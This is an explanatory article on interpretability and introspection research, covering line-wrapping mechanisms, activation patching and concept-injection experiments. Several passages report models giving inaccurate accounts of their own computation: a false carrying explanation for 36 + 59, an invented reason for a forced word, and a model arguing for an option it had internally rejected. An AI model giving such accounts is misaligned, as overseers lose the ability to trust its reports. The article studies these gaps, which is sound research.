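# Procedural and declarative variables in language models: testing which parts of a computation a model can report

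## What procedural and declarative variables are

A large language model continues text piece by piece, computing many quantities that never appear in the text. It can report some of these, called declarative variables, if a user asks. Others, called procedural variables, affect its output but never appear in its descriptions of itself. The terms come from the study of human memory, which distinguishes declarative memory for facts a person can state from procedural memory for skills.

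Line wrapping is a clear example. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a passage set in short lines. The model broke its own lines at about the right column, which requires keeping track of how many characters are already on the line. But the researchers found no number among the words that the model's internal state disposed it to say.

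### Inside the model

Text enters a model as tokens, which are whole words, parts of words, single letters or punctuation marks. Models are generally trained to predict the next token from all the tokens before it, as Budding (2025) explains in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*. In a transformer, an embedding layer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, which then passes through a stack of further layers. Each of these layers has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately.

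Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they stay the same for every prompt. Activations are the numbers the model computes from a particular text. At each token position, every layer reads from a shared vector of activations, called the residual stream, and adds its result to it. Gurnee and colleagues write that at the first layer, the residual stream encodes little more than which token is at that position. At the last layer, the model multiplies it by a fixed matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and uses these scores to choose the next token. A forward pass is one run through all the layers.

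Intermediate results lie between these two ends. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, contributed to the *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited. He pictures the computation as a graph whose nodes are concepts, each worked out from earlier ones. The natural way to evaluate (3 + 4) × 2 in a single pass includes a node for seven, although seven appears in neither the question nor the answer. Layers pass information through the residual stream, so the seven must be there. The usual hypothesis is that it is represented as a direction, a particular pattern across the vector's numbers.

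That seven is a causal variable if changing it changes what the model does. If an experimenter replaced the pattern for seven with the pattern for eight and changed nothing else, the answer should change from 14 to 16. A pattern that accompanies seven but isn't used by any later step is not a causal variable. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, separates the study of the algorithms a system runs from the study of what its internal states stand for. Calling something a causal variable involves both kinds of claim, since the state has to stand for seven and later steps have to depend on it.

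### Knowing how and knowing that

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle drew the distinction in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He argued that knowing how to do a thing does not reduce to knowing that certain statements are true. If acting intelligently required first consulting a rule and then applying it, then consulting the rule, which can itself be done well or badly, would require another rule, and so on without end.

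In 1980, Neal Cohen and Larry Squire found evidence for the distinction between procedural and declarative memory by training amnesic patients to read mirror-reversed print. The patients improved as fast as healthy people and kept the skill for months, but remembered little of the training. Such results helped produce the scheme that Zhang (2026) reviews in *Cognitive algorithms and systems of episodic memory, semantic memory and their learnings*. The scheme divides long-term memory into an explicit, or declarative, part, made up of facts and remembered events, and an implicit part, which includes skills, priming and perceptual learning.

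ACT-R, John Anderson's computer model of human cognition, stores declarative and procedural knowledge separately. It stores facts as "chunks". For example, the chunk for 3 + 4 = 7 holds pointers to three, four and seven. A separate module holds production rules, each with a condition and an action. Zhang's example of a rule is roughly: if the goal is to process a string containing the digits d1 and d2, and d3 is their sum, then set a subgoal to write out d3. The rule responds to the current goal by retrieving the chunk and using its parts.

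Zhang thinks ACT-R separates procedural from declarative knowledge in the wrong place. Knowing that d3 is the sum of d1 and d2 is understanding something about numbers, yet ACT-R puts it in a rule, and its rules have little to do with what most people mean by procedural memory, such as knowing how to ride a bicycle. Theories also disagree about which kind comes first. In ACT-R, practice turns declarative knowledge into procedural knowledge. In a rival system, CLARION, a neural network first learns by trial what to do, and when an action succeeds the program writes an explicit rule for it. Zhang prefers CLARION's order but concedes that CLARION has simulated less human behaviour. For language models, ACT-R's distinction is still more useful because it sorts items by their job in a computation, where each rule does one thing and many rules can use the same chunk.

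### What people can report about their own choices

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. In one study, shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and favoured the pair on the far right. None mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly all denied that it had mattered when the experimenters suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer such questions from shared theories about why anyone would choose a thing, so a bystander would often give the same answer.

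Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon replied in 1980 with an account of when reports are reliable. They argued that what a person attends to passes through short-term memory, and that a report given while it is still there, or just afterwards, is good evidence of it. For example, someone who thinks aloud during mental arithmetic can give the intermediate sums. Reports are less reliable when the question concerns something that was never in short-term memory, such as the cause of a preference, because the person has to infer an answer and may infer wrongly. On this account, the stockings study doesn't undermine most think-aloud reports.

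The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache hold a similar view in their part of the commentary, arguing that genuine introspection exists but is largely confined to slow, serial computation. But they also cite choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that an experimenter has switched the option they picked, and then justify a choice they never made. The dispute over human introspection has been hard to settle because nobody can replace one item in a person's short-term memory with another and see whether the person's report changes accordingly. Researchers can do this in a language model, and Dehaene and Naccache remark that such an experiment is still a dream in their own field.

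### Tacit knowledge

A language model holds no list of IF–THEN rules, so it is not obvious what it would mean for the model to have a rule or a fact. Budding draws on the philosopher Martin Davies, who in 1990 described a middle ground between explicit knowledge and mere conformity. An expert system has explicit knowledge when it stores a statement such as "Paris is the capital of France" and retrieves it to answer a question. Mere conformity requires only that behaviour fit a rule. An image classifier that tells cats from dogs may conform to "pointy ears mean cat" and equally to "slit pupils mean cat". Testing it on a picture of a dog with slit pupils could show which rule better describes its behaviour, but not what inside the network produces that behaviour.

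In Davies's sense, a system has tacit knowledge of a rule only if it has an internal structure that the rule describes and that causes the behaviour. Davies denied that neural networks could meet his conditions. Budding argues that transformers can, but calls the evidence preliminary. In the main example, Meng and colleagues edited a model's stored association to place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, and the model then put the Brandenburg Gate on the walk to the tower. One edit changed the answers to several related questions, as expected if those answers had a common cause inside the network. If the model had stored each answer separately, the other answers would not have changed.

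"Tacit" here means that an outside observer cannot read the rule off the network without a good deal of interpretive work. The term implies nothing about what the model can report. For example, a model with tacit knowledge of where the Eiffel Tower stands will still give its location when asked.

### The definitions, and why "procedural" leaves out report

A *procedural variable* is a causal variable that a model uses to carry out one operation, such as a character count used to decide where to break a line. A *declarative variable* is a causal variable whose content the model can state and pass to many other operations. The same information can exist in both forms. A *verbal report* is the model's response to a question about its own state or how it reached an answer. The report is *grounded* if it changes when an experimenter changes the internal state it describes without changing the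 visible text.

The definition of a declarative variable mentions reporting, but the definition of a procedural variable deliberately does not, so that experiments can test whether a model can report a given procedural variable. Many accounts of human skill do mention reporting when they define procedural knowledge. *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (2026), for instance, describes it as "implicit and often non-verbal". Applied to models, that wording would make procedural variables hard to report by definition, and a variable that the model reported easily could not count as procedural.

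The word "automatic" raises the same problem. Gurnee and colleagues write of automatic and flexible processing, and "procedural" and "declarative" are labels applied to their results. They call a task automatic when interfering with the model's stateable representations doesn't affect its performance, and they suggest that this could serve as an operational definition of automaticity in a language model. It could, but it would make "automatic tasks bypass the stateable representations" true by definition. The empirical finding is which tasks are automatic. Continuing a text, noticing an anomaly and recalling a fact in one step all are, which partly matches human automaticity.

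Other papers on language models use "procedural" and "declarative" differently. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) uses "declarative" for prompts that ask about the date. It traced which internal states affected the answer and found no layer or token position that mattered consistently across these prompts, although it did find a consistent pattern in an associative task. So a question in declarative form may not have a single stored item that answers it.

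*Scaffolding the Strategist* (2026) applies Ryle's distinction between knowing how and knowing that to the gap between carrying out a strategy and describing it. Its problems come from Hotelling's model of competition, in which rival sellers choose locations along a line. GPT-4.1-mini described the correct strategy in 18.5 to 33.3 percent of cases, depending on the condition, but acted correctly in only one case out of 135. GPT-5-mini did better, and under one condition it described the correct strategy and acted correctly equally often, at 25.9 percent. GPT-4.1-mini's failure is the reverse of the line-wrapping case, since it could sometimes state the strategy but almost never carried it out. However, the paper compares two kinds of answer and doesn't establish whether the same internal variable lay behind both.

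### Four ways for a quantity to go unmentioned

A model may explain how it reached an answer but leave out a quantity that an observer expected it to mention. The omission could have four different causes, and they call for different responses. For example, training the model to be more forthcoming would help directly only with the fourth.

**The information is absent.** The model reached its answer another way, so its explanation is right to omit the information. Budding recounts the case of an image classifier that recognised horses by a watermark that appeared on every horse picture in its training data. An explanation from that classifier that left out the animal's shape would have been accurate. It is hard to establish that information is absent, though, because a method can miss information that is present. The Jacobian lens, the method Gurnee and colleagues use, lists the words that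 an activation makes a model more likely, on average, to say now or later. In its basic form, it can identify only concepts that have their own single token.

A model's activations can contain information that the model doesn't use to produce its next word. Nanda points out that when a model reads "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", its activations at "Jordan" already carry much of what it has learned about him, including his connection to Chicago. The model doesn't use that connection to produce "basketball", but a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property off the activations, could still find it.

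Two recent papers report a gap between what a probe can read from a model and what the model outputs. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes one set of probes for what models encode about whether a maths problem is solvable and another for what they output about it. Both sets performed well above chance, and they lay along distinct directions. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes a readable internal signal for which of two things causes the other, in models whose yes/no answers failed to express it. A control that varied the causal vocabulary but kept the causal structure fixed showed that the probe was not only following words like "cause". A successful probe does not show that the model was using the information, so the gap in both papers could belong under this heading or the next.

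**The information is used but not reportable.** The human counterpart is blindsight. Patients with damage to part of their visual field can guess above chance where an object is, while reporting no awareness of having seen it. Gurnee and colleagues compare this with line wrapping, where the length of the line affects the model's output without passing through the representations the model reports from. The comparison is imperfect because the same model could report the length when asked, though not from the representation that it used for wrapping.

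**The information is reportable but not reported.** Gurnee and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 choose between outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then wrote the start of its reply so that it picked the option the model had rejected. Immediately afterwards, the word BUT stood out in the lens. The model raised no objection in its text. In 88 percent of cases it argued for the option forced on it, and in 11 percent it stopped. When the forced opening was instead a factual error or an obviously wrong claim about somebody else's preference, the model corrected itself or stopped nearly every time, and defended the opening in only 3 percent of cases. We infer that the objection was reportable from the form it took, and asking the model would test this directly.

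### Where the analogy with human memory is loose

In people, procedural and declarative memory are kinds of long-term memory, and brain damage can impair one kind and spare another. Zhang describes a patient without a working hippocampus who could not say whether he had eaten breakfast but could hold an intelligent conversation using what he had learned before his illness. A language model's nearest equivalent to long-term memory is its weights. Chalmers distinguishes standing beliefs, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France, from active judgments. In a network, standing beliefs would be encoded in the weights and active judgments in the activations. Procedural and declarative variables in a language model are both encoded in activations, in the same residual stream. They are two forms that one piece of information can take within a single computation. Dehaene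 and Naccache note that their own theory of the brain instead predicts specialised cells for reportable content.

A person may need weeks of practice to turn instructions into a skill, but a model can, within one prompt, put a character count into a form it can state because the question requires it. The model's weights do not change.

A closer human counterpart may be the short-term memory that Ericsson and Simon wrote about, but this comparison is also flawed because human short-term memory fades within seconds. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a transformer's attention can retrieve any representation from earlier in the text, provided an earlier layer computed it. A person asked about an intermediate step may already have forgotten it, while a model explaining the step several sentences later can still access activations from the point in the text where it took place.

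## Showing that the model uses the variable

A model that wraps its text at 50 characters might explain its line breaks without mentioning a character count. The omission is a gap in the explanation only if the model has a count and uses it. So an investigator first looks for the count in the model's activations, then changes it and checks whether the line break moves.

### Reading a variable and changing it

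To train a probe, a researcher records the model's activations on many texts, labels each activation with the true value of the variable, such as the number of characters so far on the line, and fits a formula that predicts the label from the activation. Even if the formula works on new texts, the model may not be using the information. The procedure doesn't involve the model's later layers, so it can't show whether they use it.

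In an intervention, the researcher edits the activations partway through a forward pass and runs the remaining layers on the edited activations. If changing the count from 42 to 30 makes the model break the line too late, the later layers used the count.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) lists three conditions for an internal state to represent a property. The state must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for the task, and it must be possible for the state to be wrong. A probe tests only the first condition. An intervention tests the second and, by giving the model a false count, also shows what it would mean for the state to be wrong.

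### The interchange intervention

A large enough edit to the activations will change almost any output, so a change alone is weak evidence that the model uses the variable. The researcher needs to predict which change will occur. The usual method is the interchange intervention, also called activation patching, which takes the new value from a second run of the same model.

Let N be the network and A the proposed causal model, a simple procedure with a variable V. Let h be the part of the network's activations that supposedly holds V. The researcher picks a base input b and a source input s, runs the network on s, and records the value h(s). The researcher then runs the network on b but replaces h with h(s) partway through. Doing the same to V in the causal model gives the prediction:

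N(b; h ← h(s)) = A(b; V ← V(s))

The left side is the network's output on b after the replacement, and the right side is the causal model's. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of trials in which the two agree. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, scores proposed variables this way.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the method with a tiny network that computes "and". It takes two inputs, each 1 for true or 0 for false, and has two internal units:

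h1 = 0.94 × x1 − 0.34 × x2

h2 = 0.34 × x1 + 0.94 × x2

output = h1 + h2 − 1.8

A positive output means "true". The network is right on all four possible inputs:

| Input (x1, x2) | h1 | h2 | Output | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −1.80 | false |
| (1, 0) | 0.94 | 0.34 | −0.52 | false |
| (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | false |
| (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | true |

The proposed causal model stores the first input as V1 and the second as V2, then answers "true" if both are true. Suppose h1 holds V1 and h2 holds V2. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source. In the causal model, V1 changes from false to true while V2 stays true, so the answer should become "true". In the network, h1 becomes 0.60 and h2 stays at 0.94. The output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network answers "false" and the prediction fails. There are 32 such tests, one for each unit and each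 ordered pair of inputs. Only two fail, so a researcher who tried a handful could easily miss both.

The network does contain V1, but it is spread over both units. Rotating the coordinates by 20 degrees gives y1 = 0.94 × h1 + 0.34 × h2, which equals x1 exactly, and a matching y2 that equals x2. Replacing y1 instead of h1 in the same test gives an output of 0.08, or "true", as predicted, and all 32 tests now succeed. In a large model nobody can find the right rotation by inspection, so Geiger and colleagues search for it with an optimisation procedure called distributed alignment search, which leaves the network's weights unchanged.

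### How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters

Line wrapping is a much larger example. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026, first published in October 2025), Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku wraps lines. They removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and inserted new ones so that no line exceeded a fixed width of between 15 and 150 characters. By the third line of a text, the model placed the breaks correctly with high probability.

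In one of their prompts, lines are at most 50 characters wide and the current line has reached 42. The next word is "aluminum", which with its space would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model should start a new line. The word "tin" would fit, because it would bring the line to only 46. The model therefore needs the current count, the line width and the length of a word it has not yet written. None of these is in its input, because each token arrives as an arbitrary number that doesn't indicate the token's length.

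The model's embedding vectors encode the length of each token, and attention heads add up these lengths. The heads in a layer work in parallel, each copying information from some earlier positions. In the first layer, each counting head attends to the last line break for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. This attention pattern gives a rough number of tokens since the break. The head in effect multiplies that number by about four characters per token and corrects for unusually long or short tokens. The combined output of five heads accounts for 93 percent of the variation in the true character count, and adding heads from the second layer raises this to 97 percent.

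A linear probe on the activations after the second layer does even better, at 98.5 percent. Although a linear probe can read the count, the model doesn't represent it along a straight line. When the researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages lay along a curve that twists through about six dimensions, somewhat like a helix. They argue that this is a good compromise. Along a straight line, the vectors for high counts would have to be extremely long to keep neighbouring counts distinguishable, and giving each count its own direction would take up 150 dimensions.

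The model stores the width of each completed line on a similar curve, at the position of the line break. It compares this width with the current count using attention heads called boundary heads. An attention head transforms the vectors at the current and earlier positions, then attends most to the earlier positions whose vectors best match the current one. Before this transformation, the directions for count and width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25, where 1 means identical directions. A boundary head rotates the curves so that each count lines up almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. On a 50-character line, the head therefore attends strongly to the previous line break as the count approaches 50. The same rotation works for other widths.

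A single boundary head responds about the same with 5 characters remaining as with 17, but the model has several of these heads, each tuned to a different distance, and the sum of their outputs separates the two cases. Near the end of the network, the model represents the number of characters remaining and the length of the likely next word along almost perpendicular directions, so a linear boundary can separate words that fit from words that don't.

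### Moving the line break

The researchers first removed the six-dimensional count information by setting that part of the activations to zero at one early layer. As a control, they removed random sets of six dimensions. Removing the count made the model's predictions much worse when the next token was a line break and had little effect otherwise. This suggests that the model uses those dimensions specifically for line breaking and that the edit did not just damage the model in general.

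They then changed the count to a chosen value. At the end of the "aluminum" prompt, where the count is 42, they subtracted the average activation for 42 and added the average for some other count c:

new activation = old activation − average(42) + average(c)

They did this at three neighbouring early layers and at the last two tokens, setting the count at the second-to-last token six characters lower than at the last so that the two counts were consistent. Changing only the six dimensions changed whether the model broke the line. They also edited the later estimate of characters remaining, in a case where the word "aluminum" and its full stop needed ten characters to fit. This also changed whether the model predicted a line break.

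These edits are similar to interchange interventions, but they use averages over many texts, whereas an interchange intervention would copy a value from a single source text. Averaging helps isolate the count because the topic and wording of individual texts mostly cancel out. But it tests less directly whether the value the model computes on a particular text has the predicted effect.

Another experiment changed only the text. The researchers noticed that some counting heads also attend to the string "@@", which marks positions in files that record changes to code. They reasoned that inserting "@@" into ordinary prose would disturb the count even if the line stayed the same length. It did, and the model stopped predicting the line break. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect. Strings that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to reduce the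 probability of a line break more. The experiment is good evidence for the mechanism because the researchers used their account of the mechanism to predict a surprising error before looking for one.

All of this evidence comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the finding that line length was missing from the words the model was disposed to say came from Sonnet 4.5. Combining the two results assumes that Sonnet 4.5 counts in a similar way. This is reasonable, since T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* reports comparable position features in other models, but the cleanest study would test whether the same model both uses the variable and can report it.

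### How interventions mislead

An edit can put the model in a state that no real input produces. In the "and" network, setting h1 to 1.34 on the input (0, 1) turns the answer to "true", but h1 never exceeds 0.94 on any real input, so this reveals little about how the network normally works. Interchange interventions avoid the most obvious version of this problem by using only values that some input produces. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out the formal theory, leaves the meaning of all other values undefined. But values that are normal individually can still form an abnormal combination. The failed test above paired h1 = 0.60 with h2 = 0.94, a pair that no input produces.

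Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda described a subtler version in 2023. Suppose one component of the activations, p, tracks a variable but has no effect on later layers. A second component, q, would affect later layers but is always zero in practice. Let p be −1 on the base input and 1 on the source. If a researcher copies only the value along the diagonal between p and q from the source to the base, the base state changes from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). This activates q and changes the output, although the model was using neither component to carry the variable. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied in 2024 that such results partly reflect how the experiments were set up. A sensible precaution is to check which parts of the model carry an edit's effect, as well as whether the edit has one.

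A model may use a variable even if removing it changes nothing, because the model can compute the same quantity in several places. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues found that when they disabled the heads in GPT-2 small that normally copied a name into the answer, other heads did part of the copying instead. Claude 3.5 Haiku has several sets of boundary heads at different layers, so disabling one set might have little effect even though the model normally relies on it.

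A small effect can be hard to interpret. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that removing a character-count representation at layer 5 made little difference to line breaking within the usual range of widths, but raised the average error from 7.6 to 22.5 characters at a width of 150. The model may have a second way of counting that works on shorter lines, or the removed part may matter only for long ones. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is correct. A researcher who had tested only short lines might have wrongly concluded that the model did not use the representation at all.

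A test can also succeed for a variable that the model doesn't have. Geiger and colleagues trained the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using pairs of sentences that differed by a single word. For example, "a man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies that he is talking to someone in a car. The researchers proposed that the model computes a yes/no variable for whether the first word implies the second, and they found a place in the model where the results of interchange interventions matched this proposal every time.

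But when they looked inside that representation, they found it was almost entirely made up of two parts, one identifying each word. Copying it from one run to another copied both words, and later layers could work out the relation between them. The yes/no variable gave the right predictions even though it wasn't stored there. The same check gave a different result for a small network trained to compare pairs of objects. Its representation of "these two are the same" could not be broken down into the identity of the first object, as attempts to do so performed at about chance.

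### Who chooses the variables

In each of these studies, a person proposed the variable. Some critics conclude that causal claims about language models are subjective at their foundation, because causal methods need a list of variables and cannot supply it. The epidemiologist Miguel Hernán made a related argument in 2016: the question "does obesity cause death?" has no definite answer until somebody specifies how people's weight would change, because different ways of changing it could affect health differently.

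The argument is strongest for variables such as truthfulness. A researcher who says that an attention head makes a model truthful must already have decided what counts as truthful, and can check that decision only by reading outputs and judging them. Using an algorithm to discover the variables still requires judgment, because someone chooses the data and the constraints on what the algorithm may find. Critics who make this argument recommend that researchers publish how they defined and labelled each variable, so that others can repeat the labelling and dispute it.

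A character count is easier to define, since two people who count the characters since the last line break will get the same number, but choosing it still took judgment. Gurnee and colleagues made little progress at first because they trained probes for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, including one that combined the position in the line with the line width. They did not yet know that position and width were separate variables, or that the width was stored only at line breaks. They found the right variables after using an automated method that describes activations in terms of ten million recurring patterns. Even then, they needed specially constructed texts to work out what the patterns meant. T-Tech found that automatically generated descriptions of such patterns often missed their role in counting.

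A 2025 proof by Sutter and colleagues strengthens this objection. As Geiger, Harding and Icard explain, it shows that if researchers may use any mapping between activations and variables, however complicated, then under mild conditions every network that solves a task implements every algorithm for it. Almost any proposed variable could then reach perfect interchange accuracy. Earlier work on distributed alignment search had found a limited form of this problem. The search could not make the interventions match the proposed algorithm in a small untrained network that performed at chance, but it partly succeeded in a much larger untrained network because that network had more random structure to exploit.

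Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the mathematical result but reply that a good explanation must also predict what the system does in cases not used to find the mapping. Their example is a child who is shown two shapes and two faces and can tell whether both pairs match or both differ. If the child has a general variable for sameness and can tell up arrows from down arrows, the child should also succeed when arrows replace the faces. Failure would show that the variable was narrower than proposed. They cite a study in which variables located in language models using only simple linear mappings helped predict how the models would behave on altered versions of a task.

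I would put the weight on this reply for cases like character counting, where the proposal has already made risky predictions.

After finding one boundary head, Gurnee and colleagues correctly predicted that the model would need others. They also predicted the "@@" error from the behaviour of the counting heads. These predictions could have failed even though people chose the variables.

More than one candidate variable can make the same successful predictions. In the sentence task, a yes/no variable and a pair of word identities predicted the same results, and Geiger and colleagues had to look inside the representation to distinguish them. The difference matters when a researcher asks the model about itself. If a layer holds two words and the researcher asks about the relation between them, the model may have no such relation to report from that layer. Its failure to report the relation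 would then reflect a poor choice of variable, and the researcher would need to ask about the words instead.

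## Asking the model about the variable and scoring its answer

An investigator who has found a variable that the model uses can ask the model about it. The model will almost always answer, but a plausible answer is weak evidence that the variable affected it. Models learn from human text, which is full of explanations, so they can describe many processes they don't use themselves.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

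In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku works out 36 + 59. They replaced parts of the model with a more interpretable approximation and mapped which components influenced the answer.

The model used two paths in parallel. One path estimated the rough size of the answer by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a total near 92. The other path dealt only with final digits. It contained components that respond when one number ends in 6 and the other ends in 9, like an entry in a memorised addition table, and these favoured answers ending in 5. The two results combined near the end of the network to give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. This process did not carry a one from the units column to the tens.

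When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it said it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. The researchers checked that the model had used the same two paths to produce 95 in this conversation, so the question had not prompted it to add differently.

The model's explanation of how it reached its answer was therefore false. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating text in which people explain sums, and separately learned to add by developing whatever internal process gave correct sums. As in Nisbett and Wilson's stockings study, a bystander could have given the same explanation.

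The case shows less about what the model can report. "How did you get that?" can be a request to justify the answer, and the schoolbook method is a good justification. The model might have correctly answered a narrower question, such as whether it had estimated a total near 92, but a correct answer would prove little because anyone can see that 36 + 59 is a bit more than 90.

To test whether a report depends on an internal value, a researcher has to make that value differ from the one the text implies. Suppose an edit to the final-digit path made the model answer 98. A report that depends on the internal value would change too, perhaps giving the final digit as 8, while one based on general knowledge of arithmetic would still give the sum of 6 and 9 as 15.

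### Scoring the answers

A free answer lets the model mention something the researcher did not expect, but it needs a judge. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, used another language model as the judge, and it sometimes accepted answers that did not really match. In one experiment they searched the answers for the exact word instead.

Forced-choice answers can be scored without a judge. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave models a text with ten labelled positions and disturbed the activations at one position or none. The model had to name the disturbed position or answer "none". The researchers took the answer from the model's scores for the first output token, before it had written anything that could serve as a clue. However, the labels affected the answers. On undisturbed texts, Llama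 3.1 8B correctly answered "none" 97 percent of the time when the labels were the letters A to J in order, but only 13 percent of the time when they were digits in shuffled order.

Trials without an intervention, often called sham or control trials, show how often a model reports a change that did not happen. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked two versions of Google's Gemma 3 27B whether researchers had inserted a concept into their activations. When a concept had been inserted, the base version, trained only to predict text, answered yes on about 40 percent of trials, and the version further trained as an assistant did so on 39 percent. Without an insertion, the base version still answered yes on 42.3 percent of trials and the assistant version on none, so only the assistant version's answers distinguished the two kinds of trial.

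Psychologists combine the two rates in a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the hit rate, the share of intervention trials on which the model reports a change. F is the false-alarm rate, the share of control trials on which it reports one. The function z converts each proportion to a position on a standard normal curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. A model that answers yes on every trial has equal hit and false-alarm rates, so its d′ is zero. The base version of Gemma has a d′ of about −0.06, so its many correct answers are not evidence that it can detect the insertion.

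Some researchers use AUROC instead, which suits graded answers such as confidence ratings. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen intervention trial gets a higher score than a randomly chosen control trial, with ties counting as half. Chance performance is 0.5 and perfect performance is 1.

### When the text gives the answer away

A model can also score well by working out the answer from the text. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) reports this problem in two earlier studies. In one, Li Ji-An and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 8B short descriptions of actions, some of them unethical. They trained a probe on the model's activations, sorted the descriptions into two groups by the probe's output, and gave the model examples labelled by group. The model could then predict the group of a new description, which seemed to show that it had access to its own activations.

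But the groups roughly matched the split between ethical and unethical actions, which the model could learn from the descriptions alone. Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe. The probe still defined a direction in the activations, so a model with access to that direction could have predicted the groups. Instead, the model's accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common group.

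In the other study, Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues asked models to predict how strongly they favoured a remembered fact over a false claim in the prompt, such as that Rome is the capital of France. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the embeddings of only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", taken before any layer had processed them in context. The classifier did at least as well as the models. On one measure, it scored 57 percent and Gemma 3 27B scored 48 percent. The task therefore did not require access to internal states, though the models may have had it.

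### Concept injection

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) avoids this problem by choosing a concept that does not appear in the text and adding it to the model's activations. To make a concept vector for each of 50 random words, Lindsey recorded the model's activations just before it replied to a prompt such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average activations for other words. Adding the vector for bread to the residual stream makes the model more likely to talk about bread.

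In the prompt, Lindsey told the model that researchers could inject "thoughts" into its activations and would do so on some trials. He then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. On injection trials, he began adding the vector just before the question and continued until the end of the reply.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept on about 20 percent of trials, at the layer and strength that worked best. None of the production models falsely reported an injection in 100 control trials. In one example, the vector came from text in capital letters, and Opus 4.1 reported a thought related to loudness or shouting. It reported the injection at the start of its reply, before the vector had affected any words that the model could have used to infer the injection.

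Injecting concept vectors might simply make a model say yes more often, so Lindsey injected them while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no. The number of yes answers did not rise. The model might also have claimed to detect a thought only because this let it mention the injected concept, such as bread. Lindsey therefore added an instruction to talk about any concept if it detected nothing, and Opus 4.1 still detected injections on 18 percent of 50 trials.

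The explanation in the prompt mattered a great deal. When Lindsey omitted it and asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injecting a concept raised the share of yes answers from 20 to 42 percent, but the model appeared to recognise the concept in just 2 of 50 replies.

In another experiment, Lindsey did not mention injections to the model. He showed it a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and forced the reply to be an unrelated word such as "bread". When he asked whether the model had meant to say it, the model usually called it an accident. If he injected the vector for bread into the activations before the forced reply, Opus 4.1 was more likely to say that it had meant the word. Injecting the vector after the forced reply had no similar effect. The text was the same each time, so the answer depended on the earlier activations. But the model also invented a reason why bread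 had come to mind, so a single reply can contain both a grounded claim and a made-up explanation of it.

### Criteria for an introspective report

Lindsey sets four criteria for calling a report introspective:

- **Accuracy:** the report describes the internal state correctly.
- **Grounding:** the report would have been different if the state had been different.
- **Internality:** the state affects the report directly, and not through text that the model has already written.
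- **Metacognitive representation:** the model has an internal representation of the fact that it is in the state, and the report comes from that representation.

Accuracy alone is not enough, since a model may correctly call itself a transformer because it learned to say so in training. The metacognitive criterion excludes a different case. Suppose a researcher strengthens the activations that lead to the word "love" and asks the model what it is thinking about. It might begin "I am thinking about", as most answers would, and then add "love" because that is now the most likely next word. The report would be accurate, grounded and internal, even if nothing in the model had registered that it was thinking about love.

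Asking the model whether it detects an injected thought is meant to require this extra step, because a tendency to say "bread" does not by itself make the model answer "yes". Lindsey acknowledges that this is only indirect evidence of a metacognitive representation. A report that meets the other three criteria would be enough for many practical purposes. For example, if a model's stated character count changed whenever its internal count changed, an investigator could use the report without knowing whether the model represented itself as counting.

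### Reports after the injection has ended

In Lindsey's main experiment, the vector was still affecting the model while it answered. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) steered the openly available model Qwen2.5-Coder 32B only while it processed an opening exchange with fixed wording. They stopped steering before asking whether someone had injected a concept. The only remaining traces of the vector were in the results the model had stored for that exchange, which attention can retrieve.

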